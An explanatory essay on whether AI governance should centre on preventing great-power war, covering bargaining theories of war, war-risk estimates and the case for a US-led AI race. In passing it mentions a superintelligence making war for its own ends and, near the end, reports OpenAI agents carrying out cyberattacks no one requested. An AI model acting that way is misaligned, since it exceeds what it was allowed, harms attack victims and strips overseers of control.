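# Preventing great-power war as the central goal of AI governance: a coordinated regime or a race

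## Why states fight wars that leave both worse off

A third world war would be a war in which great powers fight one another directly. Great powers are states strong enough to shape world politics and fight a major war, today mainly the United States and China, followed by Russia. All three have nuclear weapons, so such a war could kill more people than either of the first two world wars, and much faster. AI has given people a new reason to worry about one. Some writers hold that the first country to build AI far more capable than people could come to dominate all the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that this prospect could set off intense competition between the United States and China. A country that expects to lose has a reason to stop its rival, perhaps by force. Governments could respond with a coordinated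 regime, an agreement to limit, pause or jointly manage the most capable AI. Or they could race, each putting getting there first ahead of caution. Which is safer depends partly on why states go to war.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, sometimes shortened to ASI, is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary somewhat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on a possible moratorium, counts only "economically relevant domains". Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence may follow soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research could help build a better successor, which could then do the same. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose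 its will on every rival.

### A bargain should beat a war

Wars destroy lives and wealth, and governments know this before they start. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, argued that most accounts of war never deal with this fact. Foolish leaders can easily explain a war, as can leaders who enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon thought both explanations important but set them aside to ask whether two governments that judge the losses correctly could still end up fighting. The usual answer was that each side expected to gain more than it lost. Fearon argued that this isn't enough, because the two sides could agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war would eventually produce and keep what the fighting would destroy.

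Suppose two states, A and B, must divide a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, B wins it otherwise, and each side loses 10 to the war's destruction. War then has an expected value of 50 for A (60 less 10) and 30 for B (40 less 10). These add up to only 80 because the war destroys 20. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest leaves both better off than fighting.

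The same holds in general. If the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and war does damage *a* to A and *b* to B, then war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both therefore prefer to war any split that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Being stronger moves the range in A's favour but doesn't close it. The result needs only mild assumptions: that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that they can divide the prize finely enough to land inside the range.

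Fearon offered three explanations for why states sometimes go to war even though there is always a range of settlements both would prefer: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes. He found the third much less convincing than the other two.

### Private information and bluffing

Governments know things about their own armies, plans and resolve that their rivals do not, so both sides can expect to win a war. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A will hold out for at least 50 and B for at least 60, and no division of the prize can satisfy both.

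War can happen even when the two sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and A doesn't know whether B's losses from a war would be 10 or 30. B will fight rather than accept less than 30 if its losses would be 10, but will accept as little as 10 if they would be 30. A can safely demand 70, or it can demand 90 and risk a war that is worth only 50 to it. The larger demand has the higher expected value whenever A thinks there is a better than even chance that B's losses would be 30. A government that reasons perfectly well may therefore accept a real risk of war for the chance of a better deal.

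A state can't find out whether its rival is willing to fight just by asking, because even a state that dreads war gains by sounding willing. Fearon finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not stand for Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believable, a signal has to involve a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer would rather avoid. Mobilising troops does this, but it also brings war nearer.

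Strength can be as hard to communicate as resolve. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but it could not use this knowledge to win concessions. The Russians had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder.

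Private information does not explain every war. The political scientist Robert Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that if it did, war should become less likely as the two sides learn about each other. In 1939 the opposite happened. Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him, then moved towards war as the doubt went away. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way, since after some years of fighting each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do.

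### Stakes that will not divide

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was set off by a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which the candidates could not easily share. If the only possible outcomes lie outside the bargaining range, one side will prefer to fight.

Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could lead to war but doubted that this explains many wars, because states can usually pay one another or trade a loss on one issue for a gain on another. Powell went further and argued that indivisibility isn't a separate cause of war at all. If A and B cannot split a prize worth 100, they can still draw lots for it, with a 0.6 chance for A and 0.4 for B. The draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. A war with the same odds is worth only 50 and 30, because each side loses 10 by fighting, so both do better with the draw. But the loser of the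 draw can refuse to hand over the prize and fight anyway, so the draw prevents war only if both sides can be trusted to keep their promise to accept the result.

### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

A commitment problem arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise after it grows stronger. No court or police force can make states keep their promises, so a commitment problem can cause a war even between two governments that know everything about each other.

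In a variation on the earlier example, A and B both know that they will divide the prize of 100 next year, by which time A's chance of winning a war will have risen to 0.9.

| | Today | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning a war | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| What war is worth to A | 50 | 80 |
| What war is worth to B | 30 | 0 |
| The most A would concede to B rather than fight | 50 | 20 |

Next year A will be able to get 80 by fighting, so it will concede at most 20 to B. Fighting today is worth 30 to B, so B prefers to attack now.

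A also loses by this. If A could commit today to leaving B 40 next year, A would get 60 and B 40, which is 10 more for each than they get from the war. Both would accept that deal, but B knows that next year A would have no reason to settle for 60 when it could take 80 by force. Even 20 overstates what B would get, because in Fearon's model the stronger state leaves its rival only what the rival could get by fighting, which here is nothing.

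Political scientists call this a preventive war, a war begun now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Fearon points out that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept next year, not because it expects A to attack then. B also doesn't need to think A is wicked or untrustworthy by nature, because any state in A's position would have the same incentive.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the rising state's gain in what it can secure by force is larger than what peace saves. In the example, A's expected gain from war rises by 30, while peace saves 20. If A's chance of winning had risen only to 0.75, A could get 65 by fighting and might leave B as much as 35, which is more than the 30 B could get by fighting now. A deal that A would honour then exists, although A may bargain too hard to offer it. The tipping point is a chance of 0.8. If the same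 rise came in several small steps, A might be able to give B enough at each step to make waiting worthwhile.

Concessions in advance do not always prevent war. In Fearon's fuller model, the two states divide a prize in every period, and A can offer B all of it in the first. B still attacks if δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of victory before and after the shift in power, *b* is B's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next period counts relative to the present one. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. A very patient state would therefore fight over almost any lasting loss of power, since it would bear the cost of war once but live with the smaller share permanently.

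History offers some support. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), likewise treats the preventive motive as a matter of degree that depends partly on how fast and how far leaders expect their state to fall behind.

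A rising state can avoid such a war by giving away part of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this through what they called compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack. But a state may refuse to make a concession that would itself shift the balance of power against it. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, and the Finns refused, partly because they believed he would use the advantage to press for more. The two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both would rather have avoided.

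### Striking first and striking back

Preventive war differs from pre-emptive war, which a state begins because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. The danger in pre-emptive war comes from the advantage of moving first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to, because there is no sheriff to enforce the promise.

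In the running example, suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if it strikes second. Striking first is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B. A peaceful split would have to give each side at least that much to keep both from attacking, which would take 110 when there is only 100 to divide. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages ever rule out a peaceful split on their own. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he found none who argued that someone would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

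Nuclear weapons can have the opposite effect. A second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage, removes most of the gain from striking first and makes any war enormously destructive. If each side's losses from war are 60 instead of 10, a war today is worth minus 20 to B. Even if A's chance of winning later rises to 0.9, B will not attack, because ending up with nothing is better than minus 20.

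That conclusion depends on what is at stake, because the costs of war in Fearon's model are relative to the value of winning. A government would consider the destruction of a nuclear war far out of proportion to losing a border province, but perhaps not to losing its independence.

### The security dilemma

States can also frighten one another without meaning to. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), illustrates this with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also seize German trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could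 bring Britain any closer to Berlin.

Jervis uses two simple games, and states' chances of cooperating depend heavily on which one they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint only if the other also shows restraint. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who will all eat well if they trap the stag together, but may each chase a rabbit for fear that someone else will. Reassurance is the remedy in a stag hunt, but it is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, at least if the states play only once, because a state that knows its rival will hold back still gains by defecting.

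Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. The American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb centred on whether the United States could safely let the Soviets get ahead. Opponents thought it had enough of a margin that a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain".

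Fearon objected that the security dilemma may explain why states arm, but a spiral of arming and suspicion does not explain why they fail to strike a bargain before fighting. The commitment problem probably links arming to war, because an arms build-up is most dangerous when it is expected to give one side a large and sudden gain.

The bargaining theory cannot fully explain why a particular dispute leads to war. States always have secrets and lack an authority above them, yet they are at peace most of the time. Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon granted that his two main mechanisms are constant features of international politics, so they cannot distinguish the disputes that lead to war from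 those that don't. The theory is more useful for comparing situations, since it identifies changes, such as a fast shift in power, that make a bargain harder to keep.

### Superintelligence as an extreme shift in power

Superintelligence could be an extreme case of such a shift. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), describe it as a way to speed up all later military innovation, so that its owner would pull ahead in every kind of weapon at once. They fear a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would upset even the nuclear balance. In the worked example, A would then be almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, so the most it would concede to B would fall from 20 to about zero. An intelligence explosion could make the change too quick for compensation in stages. Promises would also be weaker, because no rival could punish a state with a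 decisive strategic advantage for breaking its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might bind itself in advance, concludes that it would be hard to make a credible commitment if rivals were very confident that America would gain such an advantage and abuse it, but easier if they remained unsure. It is disputed whether superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think a government would be most likely to risk war if it could see that its rival's leading AI systems were already undergoing an intelligence explosion.

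## The case for putting war prevention first

If superintelligence could shift power too fast for any bargain to hold, governments have reason to ask whether an AI policy makes war more likely. Some writers would put that question ahead of most others. They argue that a war between great powers could kill more people than almost any other event, and that the chance of one is already too high to ignore and could rise with rapid AI progress. A war would also end cooperation on AI safety and push the survivors towards reckless development. Every government wants to survive, so even bitter rivals could work together to prevent one.

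### How many people could die

Much of the quantitative work comes from one researcher, Stephen Clare. His fullest account is 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a guide for people deciding which global problems to work on. He puts the deaths in the Second World War at 66 million, about 3% of the world's population. Brian Tse, who made an early version of the case in a 2018 talk, gave a range of 50 to 80 million.

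Clare used a dataset of 95 wars between states since 1816, in which the median war killed 8,000 people in battle. The average is 334,000 because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, and the Second World War alone accounts for more than half. Past wars are therefore a poor guide to how bad the worst war could be.

States also now have around 10,000 nuclear warheads, many at least ten times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. Genghis Khan's conquests probably killed nearly a tenth of humanity over two decades, and Clare thinks a modern war might kill the same share in hours. The death toll could reach billions, particularly if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to cause a famine.

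It is much harder to say whether a war could kill everyone. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to the same dataset, and it implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. Fifty wars in the next century would then carry a risk of about 1.5%. Clare thinks this is too high because it assumes the pattern continues up to a war more than 100 times the size of the Second World War, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop long before that. He also added up separate guesses of 0.005% each for nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI, future weapons and conventional fighting, which gives a total of 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

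Clare's final estimate of the chance of an extinction-level war this century ranges from 0.025% to 1%, a fortyfold spread. He doubles both ends to include wars that would leave survivors but do lasting damage to civilisation. The forum post *Can a war cause human extinction?* disputes an earlier estimate of his, also about 1%. The first premise is therefore strong if it refers to a war that kills tens or hundreds of millions of people, but much weaker if it refers to extinction.

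### How likely a war is

Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past 500 years, which suggests a yearly risk of about 2%. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such war in 80 years would be 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. The world has gone roughly that long without one since 1945. This is some evidence that great-power war has become less common, but a one-in-five outcome could also be luck.

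In *How likely is World War III?* (2022), Clare gave some weight to both explanations. He lowered the historical rate because he thought nuclear deterrence had made war more damaging and globalisation had made peace more profitable. He estimated a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100, or about 0.8% a year. His later guide for 80,000 Hours gives about a one in three chance before 2050, a higher annual rate, because he also considered forecasts and worsening relations between the great powers. Several of the forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions.

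| Event | Period | Estimate | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | Any 80 years | 80% | 80,000 Hours: past frequency, unadjusted |
| Great-power war | To 2100 | 45% | Clare, 2022: past frequency, lowered in case war has become rarer |
| War at least as bad as the Second World War | To 2100 | About 10% | Clare, 2022: rough estimate |
| Great-power war | Before 2050 | About 33% | 80,000 Hours, 2023: overall judgement |
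| World war with over 10 million deaths | Before 2050 | 20% | Metaculus, March 2023: pooled forecasts |
| War between the United States and China | Before 2035 | 17% | Pooled forecasts, June 2023 |

These estimates cover different events. Clare counts India among the great powers, so his totals include wars between China and India. Another Metaculus question, about when any two of the ten biggest military spenders would next be at war, had a median answer of 2048. Occupied territory and 250 casualties would be enough to count as a war. The last row of the table is closest to the war that most worries people who write about AI strategy. None of the estimates isolates the effect of AI, and all of them predate the rapid AI progress of the past two years.

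More recent opinion is gloomier. *Welcome to 2036* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that 40% of experts surveyed in autumn 2025 expected another world war within ten years. About 450 people from 72 countries took part, according to Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026). The share expecting war was the same a year earlier, in *Welcome to 2035* (2025). The survey counted how many people expected a war, so the 40% is not an estimate of its probability. The respondents also came from the Atlantic Council's own network, according to *Global Foresight 2036* (2026).

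### What rapid AI progress could add

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that we should worry about AI even without knowing how it would lead to war. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024), he considers a period in which AI automates research, including weapons research, and technology changes much faster than it does now. Such a period could end the conditions under which the world has so far avoided nuclear war. With no further information, someone might think the risk as likely to fall tenfold as to rise tenfold. Even then there would be reason to worry, because the yearly risk is already fairly low, so a fall would save few lives, while a rise could be catastrophic.

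Suppose the risk is now 0.5% a year. A tenfold fall would bring it to 0.05% and a tenfold rise to 5%. If both are equally likely, the average is about 2.5%, five times the present risk.

Cotton-Barratt starts from even odds, then considers Fearon's causes of war and concludes that a takeoff would probably make things worse. Attacking might really become a state's best option. Leaders might also miss a peaceful way out because events were moving too fast for them to understand. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise warns that destabilising AI developments could "raise the odds of great-power conflict".

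AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that economic growth might ease tensions and that AI might help to monitor arms control agreements, but they consider the overall effect very hard to predict. Cotton-Barratt hopes for AI tools that help leaders make sense of events or act as judges both sides trust. But he expects the danger to come before anyone trusts such tools enough to rely on them, a guess about timing that nobody can yet check.

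### What war would do to AI safety

War prevention could matter even to someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), Clare put the chance of an existential disaster from great-power war before 2100 at 1% to 2%. An existential disaster is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Clare distinguished disasters that war causes directly from those it causes in combination with another danger. He also thought that even without fighting, hostility could damage cooperation or encourage dangerous competition.

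Good historical evidence supports this last effect. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but went on developing biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. In 2022 China broke off climate talks with the United States over a dispute about Taiwan. That year, Russian diplomats also reportedly obstructed efforts to strengthen the bioweapons convention after relations with the West collapsed over Ukraine.

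Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to do similar damage. It would leave less time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend, and would draw money and people away from safety research. Secrecy would make public debate harder. The United States and China would also find it harder to work together on safety.

An actual war might be worse still. Cotton-Barratt thinks that the survivors of a nuclear war would be more fearful and hostile, with more reason to rush towards powerful AI and less patience for caution. He thinks a war is unlikely to make humanity safer by stopping AI development, because it would set the world economy back a long way without destroying most technical knowledge. No one has seen the aftermath of a nuclear war between great powers, so his predictions are informed speculation. The historical cases all involve hostility between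 great powers rather than war, and they suggest that a long cold war could do much of the same harm to AI safety. They therefore support easing tension in general more than preventing war alone.

### Survival as a shared aim

Governments that disagree about democracy, trade and Taiwan all want to avoid destruction. Policymakers who don't believe in superintelligence can still fear nuclear war, so they could also support the goal of preventing war.

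During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did so because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to AI, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem and bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

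But a government that wants to survive may still risk its own destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. The United States took that risk in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a great power might take it again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

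In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) propose a treaty that would build AI policy on a shared interest in peace. They worry that a state might use a superintelligence to conquer the world, that a superintelligence might make war for its own ends, or that a nuclear power might attack a rival close to building a superintelligence. States would promise not to declare or fight wars against one another, and would take complaints to the United Nations. They suggest that the treaty should take effect once 40 countries have ratified it. It would provide for tracking deaths from armed conflict and require members to teach about peace. States could also sign an optional protocol on ending civil wars through negotiation. A separate convention would ban cyberweapons and weapons that use AGI or superintelligence.

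Carayannis and Draper rely on Giovanni Mantilla's archival study of why Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which set rules for the conduct of war. Mantilla, a political scientist, found that both governments acted partly out of self-interest and partly because they wanted other countries to see them as civilised. Carayannis and Draper expect the same motives to win support for a peace treaty. As more states signed, each would have less reason to fear the others and so less reason to attack first. They also hope that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would take the treaty as evidence of what humanity values, and call it "likely the only social measure that could sway an ASI's calculations".

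The treaty would add little to existing law, because members must already refrain from using force under the UN Charter. The United States, China and Russia can each veto Security Council action. Carayannis and Draper admit that the treaty might not stop a determined violator, but expect worldwide condemnation to rally resistance. They also say violations of existing weapons treaties are rare, although the Soviet biological weapons programme was a very large violation. The treaty also leaves the commitment problem unsolved, since condemnation would hardly restrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

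### How much priority to give it

In the most modest version of the claim, held by Rendall and colleagues, preventing war should be one major goal of AI policy among several. They name three dangers of a race to superintelligence. The United States could lose, since at most one side can win. The race could provoke a war, which might turn nuclear. Or humanity could lose control of AI, which they say "could be far worse" than either of the other two. They want governments to avoid a race because it would bring all three dangers, so their advice does not depend on putting war first.

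Cotton-Barratt, by contrast, wrote in 2024 that it wasn't clear to him whether the biggest risk from AI was nuclear war, misaligned AI or totalitarian lock-in, meaning a permanent dictatorship. He wanted more attention for misaligned AI than it was getting, and much more for the other ways the arrival of advanced AI could end in catastrophe.

A stronger claim is that governments should plan the rest of their AI policy around preventing war. The best argument for this is that hostility between great powers makes many other dangers worse. In a report published by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, Clare calls competition between powerful states "likely one of the biggest drivers of existential risk". If that is right, better relations would reduce the risks from nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI at the same time.

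Clare doubts that this is enough. He counts five kinds of risk that better relations would reduce, but guesses that lowering the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder than lowering one specific risk, such as a biotechnology disaster, by the same amount. If the five risks are about equally large, an hour spent on preventing war then does at most half as much good as an hour spent on one of them. Clare calls the calculation very rough, and it is about how one person should use their career. A president who can change foreign policy directly might find war prevention much easier.

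Carayannis and Draper come closest to defending war prevention as the central goal of AI governance. They propose world peace as the "minimum common value" that people and AI systems could agree on, and they expect a treaty based on it to reduce the danger of war between states and the danger from AI itself.

The strictest claim is that preventing war should override every other goal. No one appears to defend this in print. A government that followed it would have to give in to any demand backed by a credible threat of war, and would have to accept a much higher risk of losing control of AI in exchange for a slightly lower risk of war. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, written during the Biden administration, treats war caused by US-Chinese hostility as a bigger threat than AI. But someone can consider war the biggest threat without thinking that preventing it should override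 every other goal. Whether war is the biggest threat depends on how it compares with loss of control and dictatorship.

### What would change in practice

Putting war prevention first could change how a government handles export controls on AI chips. It would have to consider how China might respond to the controls, as well as how much they slow China down. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, has argued that trying to strangle China's AI progress might prompt an attempt to seize Taiwan's chip factories. But unrestricted sales also carry a risk, because they could speed up a shift in power that frightens the United States. A government focused on preventing war might therefore keep some controls but avoid any sudden tightening that left China with little to lose by using force.

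The goal of preventing war would count more clearly against a secret crash programme to build superintelligence. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Even if the technical work went well, China might see such a programme as a bid for dominance and consider attacking before it was finished. Before starting one, a government that put war prevention first would want evidence that it could reassure China. It might also offer China a share in the results. Cotton-Barratt argues that such an offer should include power as well as wealth, because many people and institutions want power for its own sake. He would start working out the terms before events move too fast for negotiation.

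Putting war prevention first would also change diplomatic priorities. Clare recommends better systems for managing international crises and tighter control of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues worry that a nuclear power that was losing ground might let AI make launch decisions. A government trying to prevent war would want an immediate agreement to keep humans in charge of those decisions. Someone concerned only with loss of control might leave that agreement until later, because it would do little to stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence.

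## The case for racing to keep a lead

A government that put war prevention first would be wary of a crash programme to build superintelligence, but supporters of a race doubt that this caution would keep the peace. If the United States held back and China built superintelligence anyway, the shift in power that makes preventive war tempting would still happen, with the United States on the losing side. Supporters also fear a close race, in which each country neglects safety because it thinks the other is about to pull away. They think the world would be safest if a democratic country or alliance got so far ahead that no one would dare to fight it.

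### Aschenbrenner's plan

The best-known version of this argument is *The Free World Must Prevail*, which former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 as part of his series *Situational Awareness*. It begins with the claim that superintelligence would decide the balance of power. His comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. He believes the leader could even destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used, though other experts dispute this.

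He does not expect China to drop out of the race. In the previous decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, which would help it power huge data centres. In his view, American AI companies also had such poor security that China could steal their algorithms or a finished model. He wants the United States to secure its labs quickly because he thinks losing would be disastrous. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with obedient machines and would no longer have to fear coups or popular uprisings.

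Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that arguments like this one combine several claims that could be true or false separately. For example, AI might be able to give one country a decisive strategic advantage, but the United States might not be able to build it soon enough. Mateusz also doubts that even a very large military advantage lets a country impose its will. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but he counts all three wars as failures because it did not get the governments it wanted. The Gulf War shows that better technology can destroy an army, but making a country accept a new political order is harder. If the American lead were large but not decisive, the race could end in another cold war, with both sides better armed than before.

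Aschenbrenner then argues that a treaty between near-equals would not last. He worries about "breakout", in which one side breaks the limits and gets too far ahead for the other to catch up. The arms control treaties of the 1980s were stable because they left each superpower with thousands of nuclear warheads, so a side that cheated by building some more would have gained little. A world without nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to build a few could threaten all the others. He thinks an AI treaty would have the same weakness if a lead of a few months could be decisive. Any government that understood superintelligence well enough to want a treaty would also understand what it could gain by breaking one. This is a serious objection to a treaty that relies on trust, but it has less force if the parties could detect cheating early enough to respond.

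Without a treaty, Aschenbrenner puts his hopes in a wide American lead. He argues that with a lead of only two months, the United States would have to rush through an intelligence explosion for fear of China. With a two-year lead, it could use part of that time to make AI safer, perhaps by pausing for six months or by moving much of its computing power from capabilities to safety research.

In Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clearly going to win the race. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He models the deal on the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, in which countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology and American military power backed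 the rules.

### Would China wait?

The plan works only if China does nothing drastic while the United States pulls ahead. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to take this for granted. They also think he assumes that the United States could then either frighten China into accepting American safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with bearable losses.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", because countries that are falling behind will want to disable the leader's data centres before it is too late. He even thinks there is a real chance that the race will end during a world war. His offer to China is partly meant to prevent a last-minute attack.

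But the timing of the offer is a problem. If the United States waits until its victory is certain, China will have little reason to believe the promise of non-interference. An earlier offer would be easier to believe, because China could still respond if the United States broke its promise. But Chinese leaders might then think they could still win, and the United States would have to give up part of the lead the plan depends on.

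Aschenbrenner's plan also seems to make inconsistent assumptions about China. He rejects a treaty because both governments would realise that falling a few months behind could be permanent, yet his plan seems to depend on China not reacting as it falls behind. A Chinese government that realised the loss could be permanent would be unlikely to do nothing.

Supporters of a race can answer that China would have few good options against a nuclear-armed country and, as Rendall and colleagues accept, would be unlikely to go to war over research that looks harmless. This answer is less reassuring about the later stages, when the American lead would be obvious and China would have more to lose by waiting.

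### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has also argued that a lead could allow time for safety work. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he suggested that a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead to make its own AI safe. He thought export controls were the best way to create such a lead, though he admitted that the approach "may be futile".

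If the United States had a two-year lead, a six-month pause would still leave it 18 months ahead. The actual lead may be much shorter. ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* (2026) puts it at seven months. The same pause would then leave the United States one month ahead, and because AI capabilities are hard to measure, it could not even be sure of that. The argument is therefore much stronger as a reason to build a wide lead than as a description of what the United States could do with its present one. It also gets harder to act on as the stakes rise, because a government that thinks a few months could decide the future of the world will not want to give any of them up.

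A country's lead also doesn't protect its companies from domestic competition. An American company that slows down may lose customers to another American company long before China catches up. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, describes this problem in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers published by the research organisation RAND. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. More efficient testing may account for some of the change, but Brundage thinks tighter competition explains part of it. American companies were ahead of China throughout this period but still hurried.

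Anthropic has since put off training a model for at least six weeks, according to Jeong Seungpil's report for the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). It also now waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. So a leading company will sometimes accept a delay, but these delays are much shorter than six months. A longer pause would probably require the government to hold all the American companies to the same rules, which winning the race with China would not by itself bring about.

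### A coalition of democracies

Amodei would prefer a group of democracies to hold the lead. In October 2024 he proposed an "entente strategy", which Mateusz singles out as more specific than most arguments for a race. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and would share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries that agreed to support its efforts to promote democracy. Its rivals would then face a stronger opponent with more supporters, and might decide they would do better to accept the same offer.

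The coalition would depend heavily on compute, meaning access to advanced AI chips. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. Anthropic made a similar case in a May 2026 policy paper. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the paper cites an analysis that put the total computing capacity of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 at only 4% of Nvidia's. Anthropic concluded that the main task for America and its allies was not to squander their advantage by helping China catch up.

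Amodei has since become more worried about speed, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that no one had asked for. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believes companies could do this without giving up the American lead.

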